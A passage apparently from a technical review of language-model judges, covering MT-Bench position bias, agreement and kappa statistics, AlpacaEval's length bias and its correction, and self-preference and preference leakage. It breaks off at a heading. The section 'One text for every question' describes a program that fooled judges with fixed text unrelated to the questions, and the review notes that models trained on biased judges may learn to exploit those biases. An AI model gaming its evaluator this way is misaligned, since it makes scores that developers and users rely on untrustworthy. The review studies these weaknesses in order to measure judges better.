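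This test was hard because even people couldn't always tell the answers apart. When GPT-4 compared answers from different models, it was consistent in 73.8% of cases for GPT-3.5 against Vicuna and in 98.8% for GPT-3.5 against LLaMA-13B. Its consistency also varied by subject, at 86% in mathematics and coding but 36% in the humanities.

One of the reversals came from a question about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-3.5 and Vicuna both wrote a bulleted list that covered bowing, business cards, punctuality, gifts and dining. GPT-4 chose GPT-3.5's list as more detailed when it came first, because it also covered dress and language, but chose Vicuna's as more detailed when the order was swapped, because it also covered job titles, eye contact and indirect communication. Both explanations describe real differences between the lists, so anyone who read only one explanation would have had little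 reason to suspect a bias.

The researchers' remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and record a win only if the same answer wins twice:

| Winner with GPT-3.5 first | Winner with Vicuna first | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 wins |
| Vicuna | Vicuna | Vicuna wins |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna | Tie |
| Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | Tie |

The etiquette question falls in the third row, so neither model gains from it. A win in one order and a tie in the other also counts as a tie.

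This rule can change which model wins a benchmark. Suppose that on 100 questions, a judge prefers model X's answer in both orders on 40, model Y's in both orders on 25, and whichever answer comes first on the other 35. X wins 75 to 25 if its answer is always shown first, but Y wins 60 to 40 if Y's answer is. The rule counts those 35 questions as ties, so X wins 40 to 25.

Swapping doubles the number of calls to the judge, and a resulting tie can mean either that the answers are equally good or that the judge couldn't compare them reliably. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested the rule with five newer judges. On MT-Bench, where people often call a tie themselves, the rule raised agreement with human verdicts by 0.7 to 4.7 points, though only the largest gain was statistically significant. On LLMBar, a set of trick questions in which one answer is clearly better, it lowered agreement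 by 1.5 to 11.1 points because it turned correct verdicts into ties. Putting the answers in random order instead avoids the extra calls. Individual verdicts remain biased, but over many questions neither model gains an advantage.

### Sums that GPT-4 could do but not mark

LMSYS had already noticed that GPT-4 graded mathematics badly, and MT-Bench suggested why. In one question, a customer buys five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. When asked directly, GPT-4 correctly calculated the total as $280. As a judge, it saw one answer of $115 and another of $295. It wrote out the correct amounts of $100, $90 and $90, but incorrectly added them up to $295 and declared the second answer correct.

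Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders, for a total of 20 verdicts. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of them. When they told it to solve the problem itself before grading, the failures fell to six. It still sometimes copied an assistant's mistake into its own working, because the prompt included the assistants' answers. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem without seeing those answers, and then gave it that solution as a reference for grading, the failures fell to three.

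Giving the judge a reference and having it solve the problem first are both clearly better than the ordinary prompt, but twenty verdicts are too few to show that the reference works better. GPT-4 wrote the reference itself, so this method helps only with problems the judge can solve. JudgeBench, a later benchmark, tests judges on harder problems.

### Why the method spread

Model judges were much cheaper than people. Wang and colleagues estimated that grading their 80 comparisons cost $2 with GPT-4 and $30 with one person working at about three minutes a question. By 2024, grading a new model on all of MT-Bench with a model judge cost about $10. At the rate LMSYS had paid its experts, having one person compare two models on all 80 questions would have cost $80.

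They were also quick enough for a developer to rerun LMSYS's script after every change to a model. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, the post that introduced MT-Bench, called human preference the gold standard but "notoriously slow and expensive to collect". It noted that other groups had already copied the method from the Vicuna announcement.

Finally, GPT-4 explained each verdict in a paragraph that a developer could read and check, whereas a vote on Chatbot Arena shows only which answer someone preferred. But an explanation can be sensible even when the verdict depends on the order in which the answers were presented, as with the etiquette question.

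*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) counts thousands of papers on model judges and argues that researchers adopted these judges before properly testing their reliability and validity. Jane Paik Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, observes that people who replace human graders with a model typically justify the switch only by reporting how often the two agree.

### What "over 80% agreement" leaves out

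The 85% figure covers only comparisons in which both GPT-4 and the expert chose a winner. With ties included, GPT-4 and the experts agreed 66% of the time on the first turn, and pairs of experts agreed 63% of the time. Two graders who each chose at random among A, B and a tie would agree 33% of the time.

The published percentages and vote counts make it possible to work out roughly what happened in the 1,343 first-turn comparisons between GPT-4's verdict and an expert's vote:

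| Outcome | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both chose the same winner | 54% |
| Both recorded a tie | 12% |
| One chose a winner and the other recorded a tie | 24% |
| They chose opposite winners | 10% |

The 85% comes from the first and last rows alone, as 54 out of 64. GPT-4 seldom contradicted an expert, which is a point in its favour. But in about a quarter of the comparisons, one picked a winner and the other called a tie. GPT-4's ties include the cases in which it changed its verdict when the two answers were swapped.

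Leaving out ties can make an unreliable judge look good. Without ties, Claude-v1 also agreed with the experts 85% of the time, although it had favoured the first answer in three-quarters of the position tests. When it changed its verdict after the answers were swapped, the result counted as a tie, so these reversals were left out along with the real ties. With ties included, its agreement fell to 54%, well below GPT-4's 66%.

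The figure is also an average over pairs that were mostly easy to tell apart. The judge's mistakes matter more when the models are close. Suppose experts prefer model X to model Y in 60% of comparisons, and the judge gives the opposite verdict in 30% of cases, at random. The judge will then prefer X in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of comparisons. The order is still right, but X's lead over an even split shrinks from ten points to four, and the standard error on MT-Bench's 160 turns is also about four points. If the judge's mistakes are not random, for instance because it favours longer answers or its own, the order may be wrong, and adding more questions won't correct it.

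MT-Bench stopped separating most of the best models. GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of 10 at the start, which left little room for better models to score higher. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports that MT-Bench could confidently tell apart only 22.6% of the pairs among 20 leading models. Its replacement, Arena-Hard, uses questions from Chatbot Arena's visitors. It could tell apart 87.4% of the pairs and cost $25 per model to run. Arena-Hard compares each model's answers with those of an early version of GPT-4, and each pair of answers is judged in both orders.

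In the same study, a model's score could depend heavily on the choice of judge. Yi-34B, an open model, scored 23.1% on Arena-Hard when a later version of GPT-4 was the judge and 46.6% when Claude 3 Opus was. LMSYS found that Claude was more lenient about small mistakes in code and mathematics. The GPT-4 judge's ranking of models was closer than Claude's to the ranking from Chatbot Arena's votes.

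### Twenty-one newer judges on the same questions

In spring 2026, Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested 21 judges from nine companies on 2,391 of MT-Bench's human-graded comparisons in *Reliability without Validity*. The judges ranged from small, cheap models to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They agreed with the human verdicts 79% to 85% of the time, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability by 34 to 41 points.

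About half of that gap appears to come from how ties are handled rather than from the correction for chance. The agreement figure leaves out every comparison that the human called a tie, while the kappa appears to include them. Norman and colleagues describe the labels as A, B and tie, with chance agreement of about a third. With 85% agreement, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. The kappa they report for such a judge is about 0.48, which requires an observed agreement of only 65%.

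That is very close to the 66% that GPT-4 scored in 2023 with ties included. It also fits Soumik's finding that agreement on MT-Bench, counting ties, ranged from 58% to 71% depending on the judge and the prompt.

Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the human verdicts 84.8% of the time but had a kappa of 0.489, a gap of about 36 points. Including ties lowers its agreement to about 66%, which accounts for 19 of those points, and correcting for chance accounts for the other 17. Norman and colleagues instead attribute the large gap on MT-Bench to its evenly balanced labels, which they mistakenly say raise chance agreement. Chance agreement is higher when labels are lopsided.

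A fairer comparison uses the same set of verdicts for both measures. The table assumes chance agreement of 50% without ties and 33% with them:

| Graders compared | Agreement without ties | Kappa without ties | Agreement with ties | Kappa with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts (2023, first turn) | 81% | 0.62 | 63% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 and an expert (2023, first turn) | 85% | 0.70 | 66% | 0.49 |
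| Claude Opus 4.6 and the human verdict (2026) | 85% | 0.70 | about 66% | 0.49 |

A kappa of 0.49 is modest, but two experts reach only about 0.45 with each other. On these questions, model judges agree with individual people about as well as people agree with one another. The low kappas partly reflect how often people disagree about which answer is better.

The last two rows are almost identical, although three years of rapid progress separate the models. Differences in procedure may have affected the results: Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders, while Norman and colleagues used one order for this part of their study and suppressed the newer models' step-by-step reasoning. But the more likely explanation is that the experts disagree among themselves, which leaves a better judge little room to improve its score. MT-Bench can still be used to identify bad judges, but it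 is now a poor way to find the best of the good ones.

### Judges that repeat themselves

Norman and colleagues also tested for position bias, which they define as how far the first answer's share of wins is from 50% when the judge sees every pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest bias, at 0.002. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, had the highest, at 0.192, which would mean it picked one position about 69% of the time. The leading models mostly had low bias, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.094.

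These values are probably better for ranking the judges than for measuring the size of the bias. Qwen's verdict changed with the order on 18.9% of pairs. If it called no ties, each pair with an unchanged verdict would give one win to each position. Even if all the remaining pairs favoured the same position, that position would get only 59% of the wins, so the bias would be at most 0.095, half the reported figure. Several other judges show the same pattern, so the reported values may be the difference between the two positions' shares of wins instead of one share's distance from 50%.

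The size of the bias also depends on the test. Soumik found a bias of no more than 0.04 in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.125 in the larger study. But Soumik's test used pairs of identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie. Zheng and colleagues reported that even the judges of 2023 did so, yet still had strong position bias when the answers were merely similar. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 17 of 29, although Norman and colleagues had found almost the same small bias in both.

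Running a judge several times on the same question doesn't reveal position bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent. Norman and colleagues repeated each comparison three to five times and measured how well the verdicts matched, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Of the 17 judges in this test, Qwen 3 8B scored highest at 0.992 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came second at 0.988, but they were also the two most biased judges in the whole study. An evaluator therefore has to swap the answers as well as repeat the question.

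### Where human grades help most

Swapping the order of the answers also helps identify which verdicts a person should check. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each of their 80 comparisons six times, three in each order, and averaged the scores. The result matched the majority of their three human graders on 62.5% of questions. They then used human verdicts for the 20% of questions on which GPT-4's verdicts varied most. Agreement rose to 73.8%, slightly above the individual human graders' average of 71.7%. This cost $23, compared with $30 for one human grader.

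Some of that improvement was automatic, because the human majority was also the answer key. But replacing 16 verdicts corrected nine mistakes, so GPT-4 had been wrong on 56% of the questions where its verdict varied. That made variation a useful warning sign, though GPT-4 was also wrong on 33% of the other questions.

Kim proposes a more formal version, in which the model grades every answer and people grade a sample. The sample shows how the model's grades relate to human ones, so the evaluator can use both to estimate the result. People grade more answers of the kinds where the model's grades are a poor predictor of human ones. The evaluator can also calculate in advance how many human grades the study needs, which they couldn't do from an agreement rate measured on somebody else's benchmark.

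## AlpacaEval and the reward for long answers

AlpacaEval was another early benchmark that used GPT-4 as a judge. Researchers at Stanford University released it in May 2023, a month before LMSYS published MT-Bench. It has 805 instructions, about ten times as many as MT-Bench, but no follow-up questions. Most of the instructions are simple requests, such as "How did US states get their names?", and the researchers chose them to resemble what people had typed into a public demo of their Alpaca chatbot.

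AlpacaEval compares every model with the same baseline model, whose answers come stored with the benchmark. The new model responds to all 805 instructions, and the judge picks the better answer in each pair. The order of the two answers is random, so position bias should average out. The model's score is its win rate against the baseline.

In the first version of AlpacaEval, the opponent was text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and GPT-4 beat it 95.3% of the time. That left little room for better models to score higher, so in January 2024 AlpacaEval 2.0 made a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, both the opponent and the judge. GPT-4's win rate fell to 23.6%. The new version also counts partial wins. If the judge gives the tested model's answer a 70% chance of being the better one, that model gets 0.7 of a win.

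### Why developers used it

Grading a model with version 2.0 took less than three minutes and cost less than $10, according to AlpacaEval's documentation. The Stanford team had checked the original judge against crowd workers, who cost $300 and took about ten hours per thousand comparisons, while GPT-4 cost $13.60 and took 24 minutes. Papers such as *RainbowPO* (2024) used AlpacaEval to compare training methods. The documentation recommends it for this kind of work but warns against using it to decide whether a model is ready for release.

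GPT-4 also seemed accurate. The Stanford team had four crowd workers grade each of about 650 pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with the majority 69.2% of the time, while a single worker agreed with the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time. Always picking the longer answer matched the majority 62.2% of the time, only 3.5 points below a single worker.

That rule ranked models poorly, though. Its ranking of nine models had a correlation of 0.27 with the human ranking, compared with 0.97 for GPT-4's. Nine models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but the gap is large enough to show that a grader can agree with people on many individual answers and still put the models in the wrong order.

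### Longer answers, higher scores

The Stanford team knew from the start that GPT-4 tended to prefer longer answers. When the two answers differed by more than 30 characters, GPT-4 chose the longer one 68% of the time, or 74% with the prompt that LMSYS had used to grade Vicuna. But the crowd workers chose the longer one 64% of the time, so the team did not correct for the preference.

The reward for long answers became a problem once developers began competing for places on AlpacaEval's public leaderboard. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told several models either to give as much detail as possible or to be as concise as they could without leaving out anything necessary. Against its own ordinary answers, GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of the time when concise and 64.3% when detailed. Claude 2.1 rose from 15.7% to 24.4% when asked for detail, overtaking Mixtral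 8x7B, an open model that scored 18.3%.

Some models on the leaderboard were already giving very long answers. In March 2024, a model that the company Snorkel had built on one of Mistral's small open models had a win rate of 34.9%, with answers averaging 2,616 characters. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, had a win rate of 29.0%, with answers about half as long.

### The repeated-list test

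An answer can be longer because it contains more information or because it repeats itself. Zheng and colleagues had tested repetition in their MT-Bench study. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding anything new, and put the reworded list in front of the original. A list of five items became a list of ten, with every point appearing twice.

The judges compared each padded answer with the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 preferred it in two (8.7%). With so few answers, GPT-4's true failure rate could be from about 1% to 28%, but it was clearly much better than the other two at rejecting padded answers.

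GPT-4 could therefore usually recognise plain repetition, yet its successor gave much higher scores to models that had been asked for more detail. These results are compatible because a detailed answer usually does say more, but it's hard to decide how much of the extra credit it deserves.

### Setting the length difference to zero

Dubois and colleagues tried to estimate what each model's win rate would have been if its answers had been as long as the opponent's. They used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several factors. For a given model and instruction, the formula is

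P(model wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + φ · tanh(*d*/*s*) + ψγ))

The three terms added together in the exponent stand for the model, the length of its answer and the instruction:

- θ is the model's general strength against the opponent.
- *d* is how much longer the model's answer is than the opponent's, *s* is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so the first few hundred extra characters count for more than the next few hundred.
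- γ reflects how difficult the instruction is for the opponent, and ψ is how much that matters for this model.

The researchers first estimate γ for every instruction, using the verdicts on all the models in the ranking. They then keep those values fixed and estimate θ, φ and ψ for each model from its own 805 verdicts, so adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the old ones. Finally, they set the length term to zero, calculate the model's chance of winning on each instruction, and average the results to get the length-controlled win rate.

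Suppose a model has θ = −0.4, φ = 0.8 and ψ = 1, and that *s* is 500 characters. For three instructions, the formula gives these results:

| Extra characters | Length term | Instruction term | Chance of winning | Chance with the length term at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.5 | 70.5% | 52.5% |
| 500 | 0.61 | 0 | 55.2% | 40.1% |
| 250 | 0.37 | −0.5 | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| Average | | | 54.2% | 40.5% |

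In the first row, the terms add up to −0.4 + 0.77 + 0.5 = 0.87, which gives a 70.5% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is 0.1 and the chance is 52.5%. Over the three instructions, the model appears to beat the opponent, but it loses according to the corrected figure.

The formula keeps two useful properties of an ordinary win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and if A beats B 60% of the time, B beats A 40% of the time. Dividing the win rate by answer length would lose both properties.

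### What the correction changed

The correction made scores much less sensitive to the instruction about length. These are win rates in percent:

| Model | Concise, raw | Concise, corrected | Usual, raw | Usual, corrected | Detailed, raw | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
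| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |

Mixtral's corrected score barely changes between its concise and detailed answers, but Claude 2.1's still rises by 12 points. Either the correction is incomplete or Claude's detailed answers really were better.

On the leaderboard, Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4%, while Snorkel's model fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged only 1,140 characters, climbed 20 places. The largest drops were mostly among open models trained on preferences between answers. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's bias toward long answers. Developers could have exploited this bias unintentionally by keeping whichever version of a model scored best.

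After the correction for length, AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across the 38 models in both rankings. The improvement falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The Arena's voters also tend to favour long answers, so removing a preference that the judge and the voters shared equally should have lowered the correlation. The increase still suggests that the judge rewarded length more than the voters did.

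The correction also let developers cheat in a new way. A developer could shorten every answer that the model was likely to lose with anyway, and the formula would then attribute the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to a set of GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the corrected rate was 25.9%. They added a mild penalty on large values of φ, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2% and barely affected entries that had not been manipulated.

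### When a longer answer is worth more

Like Chatbot Arena's style adjustment, the correction can penalise an answer for being more useful. If a user asks about a drug's side effects and one model lists four while another lists eight, all correct and relevant, the correction treats part of the second model's advantage as bias.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, by Hu, Song and colleagues, attributes a judge's preference to two properties of an answer. "Desirability" covers qualities such as correctness and consistency, which don't depend on length. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, which does depend on length. Their experiments suggest that length affects verdicts through information mass.

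Dubois and colleagues concede that comparing answers as if they were equally long is a "simplifying assumption". They argue that people use the leaderboard to compare models, so a model's score shouldn't depend so heavily on one line in its prompt. They also point to the better match with Chatbot Arena. AlpacaEval's documentation suggests that the crowd workers' preference for length may reflect how the team collected the verdicts more than what people want. There were only 16 workers, and they tended to put style ahead of factual accuracy. The AlpacaEval website says it is unclear whether longer answers are more useful in practice.

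This is a good defence of using the corrected score to rank models. It's less convincing for someone who wants to know how useful a model's answers are without follow-up questions, since a model that leaves things out unless asked has a disadvantage. AlpacaEval publishes both the corrected and uncorrected scores, and a large gap between them is a reason to read some of the answers.

Hu and colleagues avoid the assumption by having the judge compare answers of similar length. In a 2024 version of the paper, they used this method to examine DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They found that DPO improved the answers, but the ordinary AlpacaEval score overstated the gain because the answers had also become longer.

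### One text for every question

The judge had other weaknesses besides its preference for long answers. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, which Zheng, Pang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2025, describes a program they submitted that returned the same text whatever the question. (This is a different Zheng from the one who led the MT-Bench study.) The text had nothing to do with the instructions, so it should have lost nearly every comparison, but it reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had scored 8.99.

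The result shows that something in an answer other than its quality can decide the judge's verdict. Correcting for length didn't help because length wasn't the cause. The judge's record of agreeing with people didn't protect against the trick, because researchers had measured that agreement on answers meant to be helpful, not on text written to fool the judge. Keeping the questions secret would not have prevented it either, since the text did not depend on them.

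Anyone who read a few of the program's answers would have noticed the problem at once, so this does not show that ordinary leaderboard entries were fraudulent. But contributors could generate the answers and run the judge themselves, and AlpacaEval's maintainers had time to verify only models that reached the top five. Milder versions of the problem are harder to spot. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, warn that a model trained to please a biased judge may learn to exploit the bias instead of giving better answers.

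The official leaderboard has not changed since December 27, 2024, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, and OpenAI has since withdrawn the model that served as its judge. But developers still use newer models as judges, and researchers disagree about whether those models favour long answers.

### Whether newer judges still favour length

The main evidence that length bias has faded comes from Norman and colleagues' study of 21 judges on MT-Bench. For each judge, they measured how strongly the verdict correlated with the difference in length between the two answers. The highest correlation was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini, and 17 of the 21 judges were below 0.005. They recommend that evaluators stop treating length bias as a leading concern in standard pairwise comparisons, but caution that they used only one prompt and do not consider the problem solved.

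These values are surprisingly low. If better answers tend to be somewhat longer, even an unbiased judge should choose the longer answer more than half the time. A correlation of 0.01 means the longer answer wins about 50.5% of the time, whereas a judge that chose it 65% of the time would have a correlation of roughly 0.3. AlpacaEval's crowd workers chose the longer answer 64% of the time.

Length and quality may have been unrelated in these MT-Bench answers. Or the judges may have favoured length, but the longer answers were worse, so the two effects cancelled out. The values would also be near zero if the calculation failed to reverse the length difference when the answers swapped places. The correlation alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because it includes no human verdicts on the same answers and does not hold their quality constant.

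Soumik tried to hold quality constant by comparing 50 answers with expanded versions about 2.8 times as long. The expansions were not supposed to make the answers any better, so an unbiased judge should have called a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. Norman and colleagues had tested the same five judges:

| Judge | Bias score (Soumik) | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) |
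|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured the longer versions, even though their correlations in the other study were close to zero. With 50 pairs, the standard error of a bias score is at most 0.14, so the results for GPT-4o and Claude are compatible with no bias at all, and the one for Gemini 2.5 Flash is borderline. (One summary in the paper says that all five judges preferred the shorter versions, but its own figures contradict this.)

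Soumik also gave the judges 25 pairs in which one answer had been cut off partway. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so Claude's slight preference for shorter versions doesn't mean it ignores missing content. The experiment's weak point is its assumption that the expanded answers were no better. Some may have been clearer, in which case choosing them would be reasonable.

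A judge can also pick a bad long answer because it fails to identify the right one. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which one answer correctly states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and the other states that "after detailed examination" 0.11 is greater. A judge that picks the second might favor longer answers or might compare decimals incorrectly. For their benchmark, they therefore take pairs that the judge has already graded correctly, change a feature that shouldn't matter, and check whether the verdict changes.

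The most recent study, *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and had 12 models judge each pair in both orders. Most of the English instructions came from AlpacaEval. On average, the models chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people. Ten of the 12 models favoured longer answers more than people did.

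The difference of 4.7 points is modest, but it depends on how much the answers differ in length. On overall quality, judges chose the longer answer almost exactly as often as people did when the lengths differed by less than a quarter, but 9.1 points more often when it was at least twice as long as the other. This may help reconcile the studies, since Soumik's expanded answers were nearly three times as long as the originals. A judge may therefore be fair to two models that write at similar length but favor one that writes far more than its rival.

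The gap was also larger when the judges assessed how natural an answer sounded (6.5 points) than when they assessed whether it did what the user had asked (1.4 points). It was between 7.5 and 8.9 points in English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu. In Hindi, where people strongly favoured longer answers, the judges chose longer answers slightly less often than people did.

PRIMEAPE has the advantage of a human baseline, but its longer answers also differed from the shorter ones in content, as Mikhailov and colleagues acknowledge. The judges may have been responding to extra information that people overlooked or didn't want. Only one person graded each pair before a second check, so the study can't show how much people would have disagreed with each other. Having people grade Soumik's expanded answers would show whether the judges that preferred them were wrong. That experiment would also need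 newer judges, because none of the three studies tested a model released after March 2026.

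## GPT-4 grading its own writing

In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo judged each model's answers against its own. Such a judge may show self-preference, rating its own outputs, or those of related models, higher than other graders do. But a high score for its own answer doesn't by itself prove bias, because that answer may be better.

In their 2023 MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues checked whether language models used as judges favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some other models. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to tell whether the bias was real. They noted that a controlled test would be difficult because it's hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

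### Picking out its own summaries

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether judges prefer their own writing because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries, 1,000 each from the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail collections.

Each judge saw an article with two summaries, its own and one by another model or a person. One prompt asked which summary was better, and a separate prompt asked which one the judge had written. The researchers converted the probabilities of the two possible replies into a score from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores from both orders of the summaries. Swapping the summaries reversed GPT-4's preference 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time.

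GPT-4 picked out its own summary with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. All the judges tended to prefer their own summaries. The study had no human verdicts on quality, but the judges' scores can be checked against each other. If GPT-4 prefers its own summary to GPT-3.5's on 70 of 100 articles, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own on 50, then both must have preferred their own on at least 20 of the same articles, and quality alone can't explain both choices. The self-preference scores in this example, 0.7 and 0.5, add up to more than 1, as did the scores for every pair of models in the study.

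The team then used 500 articles to train GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but not GPT-4, to identify their own summaries. Both trained models reached over 90% accuracy. Across the training runs, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition, even when the researchers trained a model on one collection and tested it on the other.

Panickssery and colleagues infer that models prefer their own summaries because they recognise them. They checked whether training had made the models' summaries better, but judges slightly preferred the summaries from before training. They also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the summary with more vowels, and found the same linear relationship between recognition and preference. In another test, they labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary wrongly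 labelled as their own, but on CNN/DailyMail the swap made no clear difference.

The researchers call this initial evidence, which seems right. Both prompts ask for a choice between two summaries, so a model trained to pick its own under one prompt may have done the same under the other. The label test avoids that problem, but it worked on only one collection, and it shows a preference for the model's name rather than its writing.

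### A preference for predictable text

A judge might also favour its own writing without recognising it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest that judges like text they find predictable, and a model's own text is usually predictable to it. The standard measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁))

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gives each token, as in the GSM1k study's test for memorised text. A model has a perplexity of 2 if it gives every token a 50% chance, and 10 if it gives every token a 10% chance.

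Wataoka and colleagues used answers and votes from Chatbot Arena. They could measure perplexity for six of their eight judges, but not for GPT-4. Most of the six favoured low-perplexity answers, and several did so more strongly than people did. When the researchers compared answers of similar perplexity, four of the six chose their own about as often as other models' answers.

GPT-4 had the highest self-preference score of the eight judges, at 0.52. These are its verdicts on pairs that included one of its own answers:

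| | GPT-4 chose its own answer | GPT-4 chose the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| People preferred GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 |
| People preferred the other answer | 160 | 118 |

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred GPT-4's answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The score is the difference between those two rates.

That score depends on how often people prefer GPT-4's answers as well as on the judge's bias, so it can be large even when the bias is small. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 87.6% of these pairs. A judge that ignored the text and picked GPT-4's answer at random at the same rate would score 0.876 − 0.124 = 0.75. GPT-4 chose its own answer in 89.9% of the pairs, only 2.3 percentage points more often than people did.

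More recent evidence suggests that predictability only partly explains self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured self-preference as a ratio, where 1 means none. Among the quarter of outputs most predictable to each judge, the ratio was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark, though only 1.03 on a medical one. On the coding benchmark, it reached 1.88 for outputs that the judge identified as its own.

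### Models trained on the judge's writing

A judge may also favour a model trained on the judge's own writing. Developers often train a new model on answers written by a stronger one, and may then use the stronger model as the judge. Vicuna, for example, was trained on ChatGPT conversations before GPT-4 graded it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave this bias its name in *Preference Leakage*.

In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B were then trained on each set of answers. The trained models were compared in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, with the three models that had written the answers as judges.

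For each pair of students, the researchers compared the two teachers' verdicts. Suppose the GPT-4o student beats the Gemini student 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges but only 40% when Gemini does. Its average win rate is 50%, and its win rate under its own teacher is 20% higher than that. The same is true of the Gemini student, so the pair's preference leakage score is 20%. Both judges see the same answers, so a difference in quality alone can't produce the score.

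The bias was stronger when the judge was more closely related to the model that wrote the training data. These are the average scores for the GPT-4o and Gemini students built on Mistral:

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself trained on the judge's answers, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer had itself trained on the judge's answers, using different prompts | 22.3% |
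| Same family, similar generation | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation | 2.8% |

For two evenly matched students, a score of 23.6% would mean that each wins about 62% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 38% with the other. But when the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero (−0.1% for the Mistral students and 1.7% for the Qwen ones). Every large effect between different teachers involved Gemini, so other pairs may not show a bias of the same size.

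Recognition doesn't seem to explain this bias, because the judges did no better than chance at identifying their students' answers. But a small classifier identified a student's teacher 82.4% of the time, so the answers carried traces of the teacher. In a later test, another model rewrote the answers to remove distinctive style, which cut the bias score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing distinctive formatting instead cut it to 9.8%.

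The score also depended on how the students learned. It was 23.6% when they imitated the teacher's answers, but 5.2% when they learned from the teacher's preferences between pairs of answers. It rose with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, with no clear safe level. Most developers don't disclose what their models trained on, so an evaluator often can't tell whether a judge is grading a model trained on the judge's own output.

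### How much of the preference is deserved

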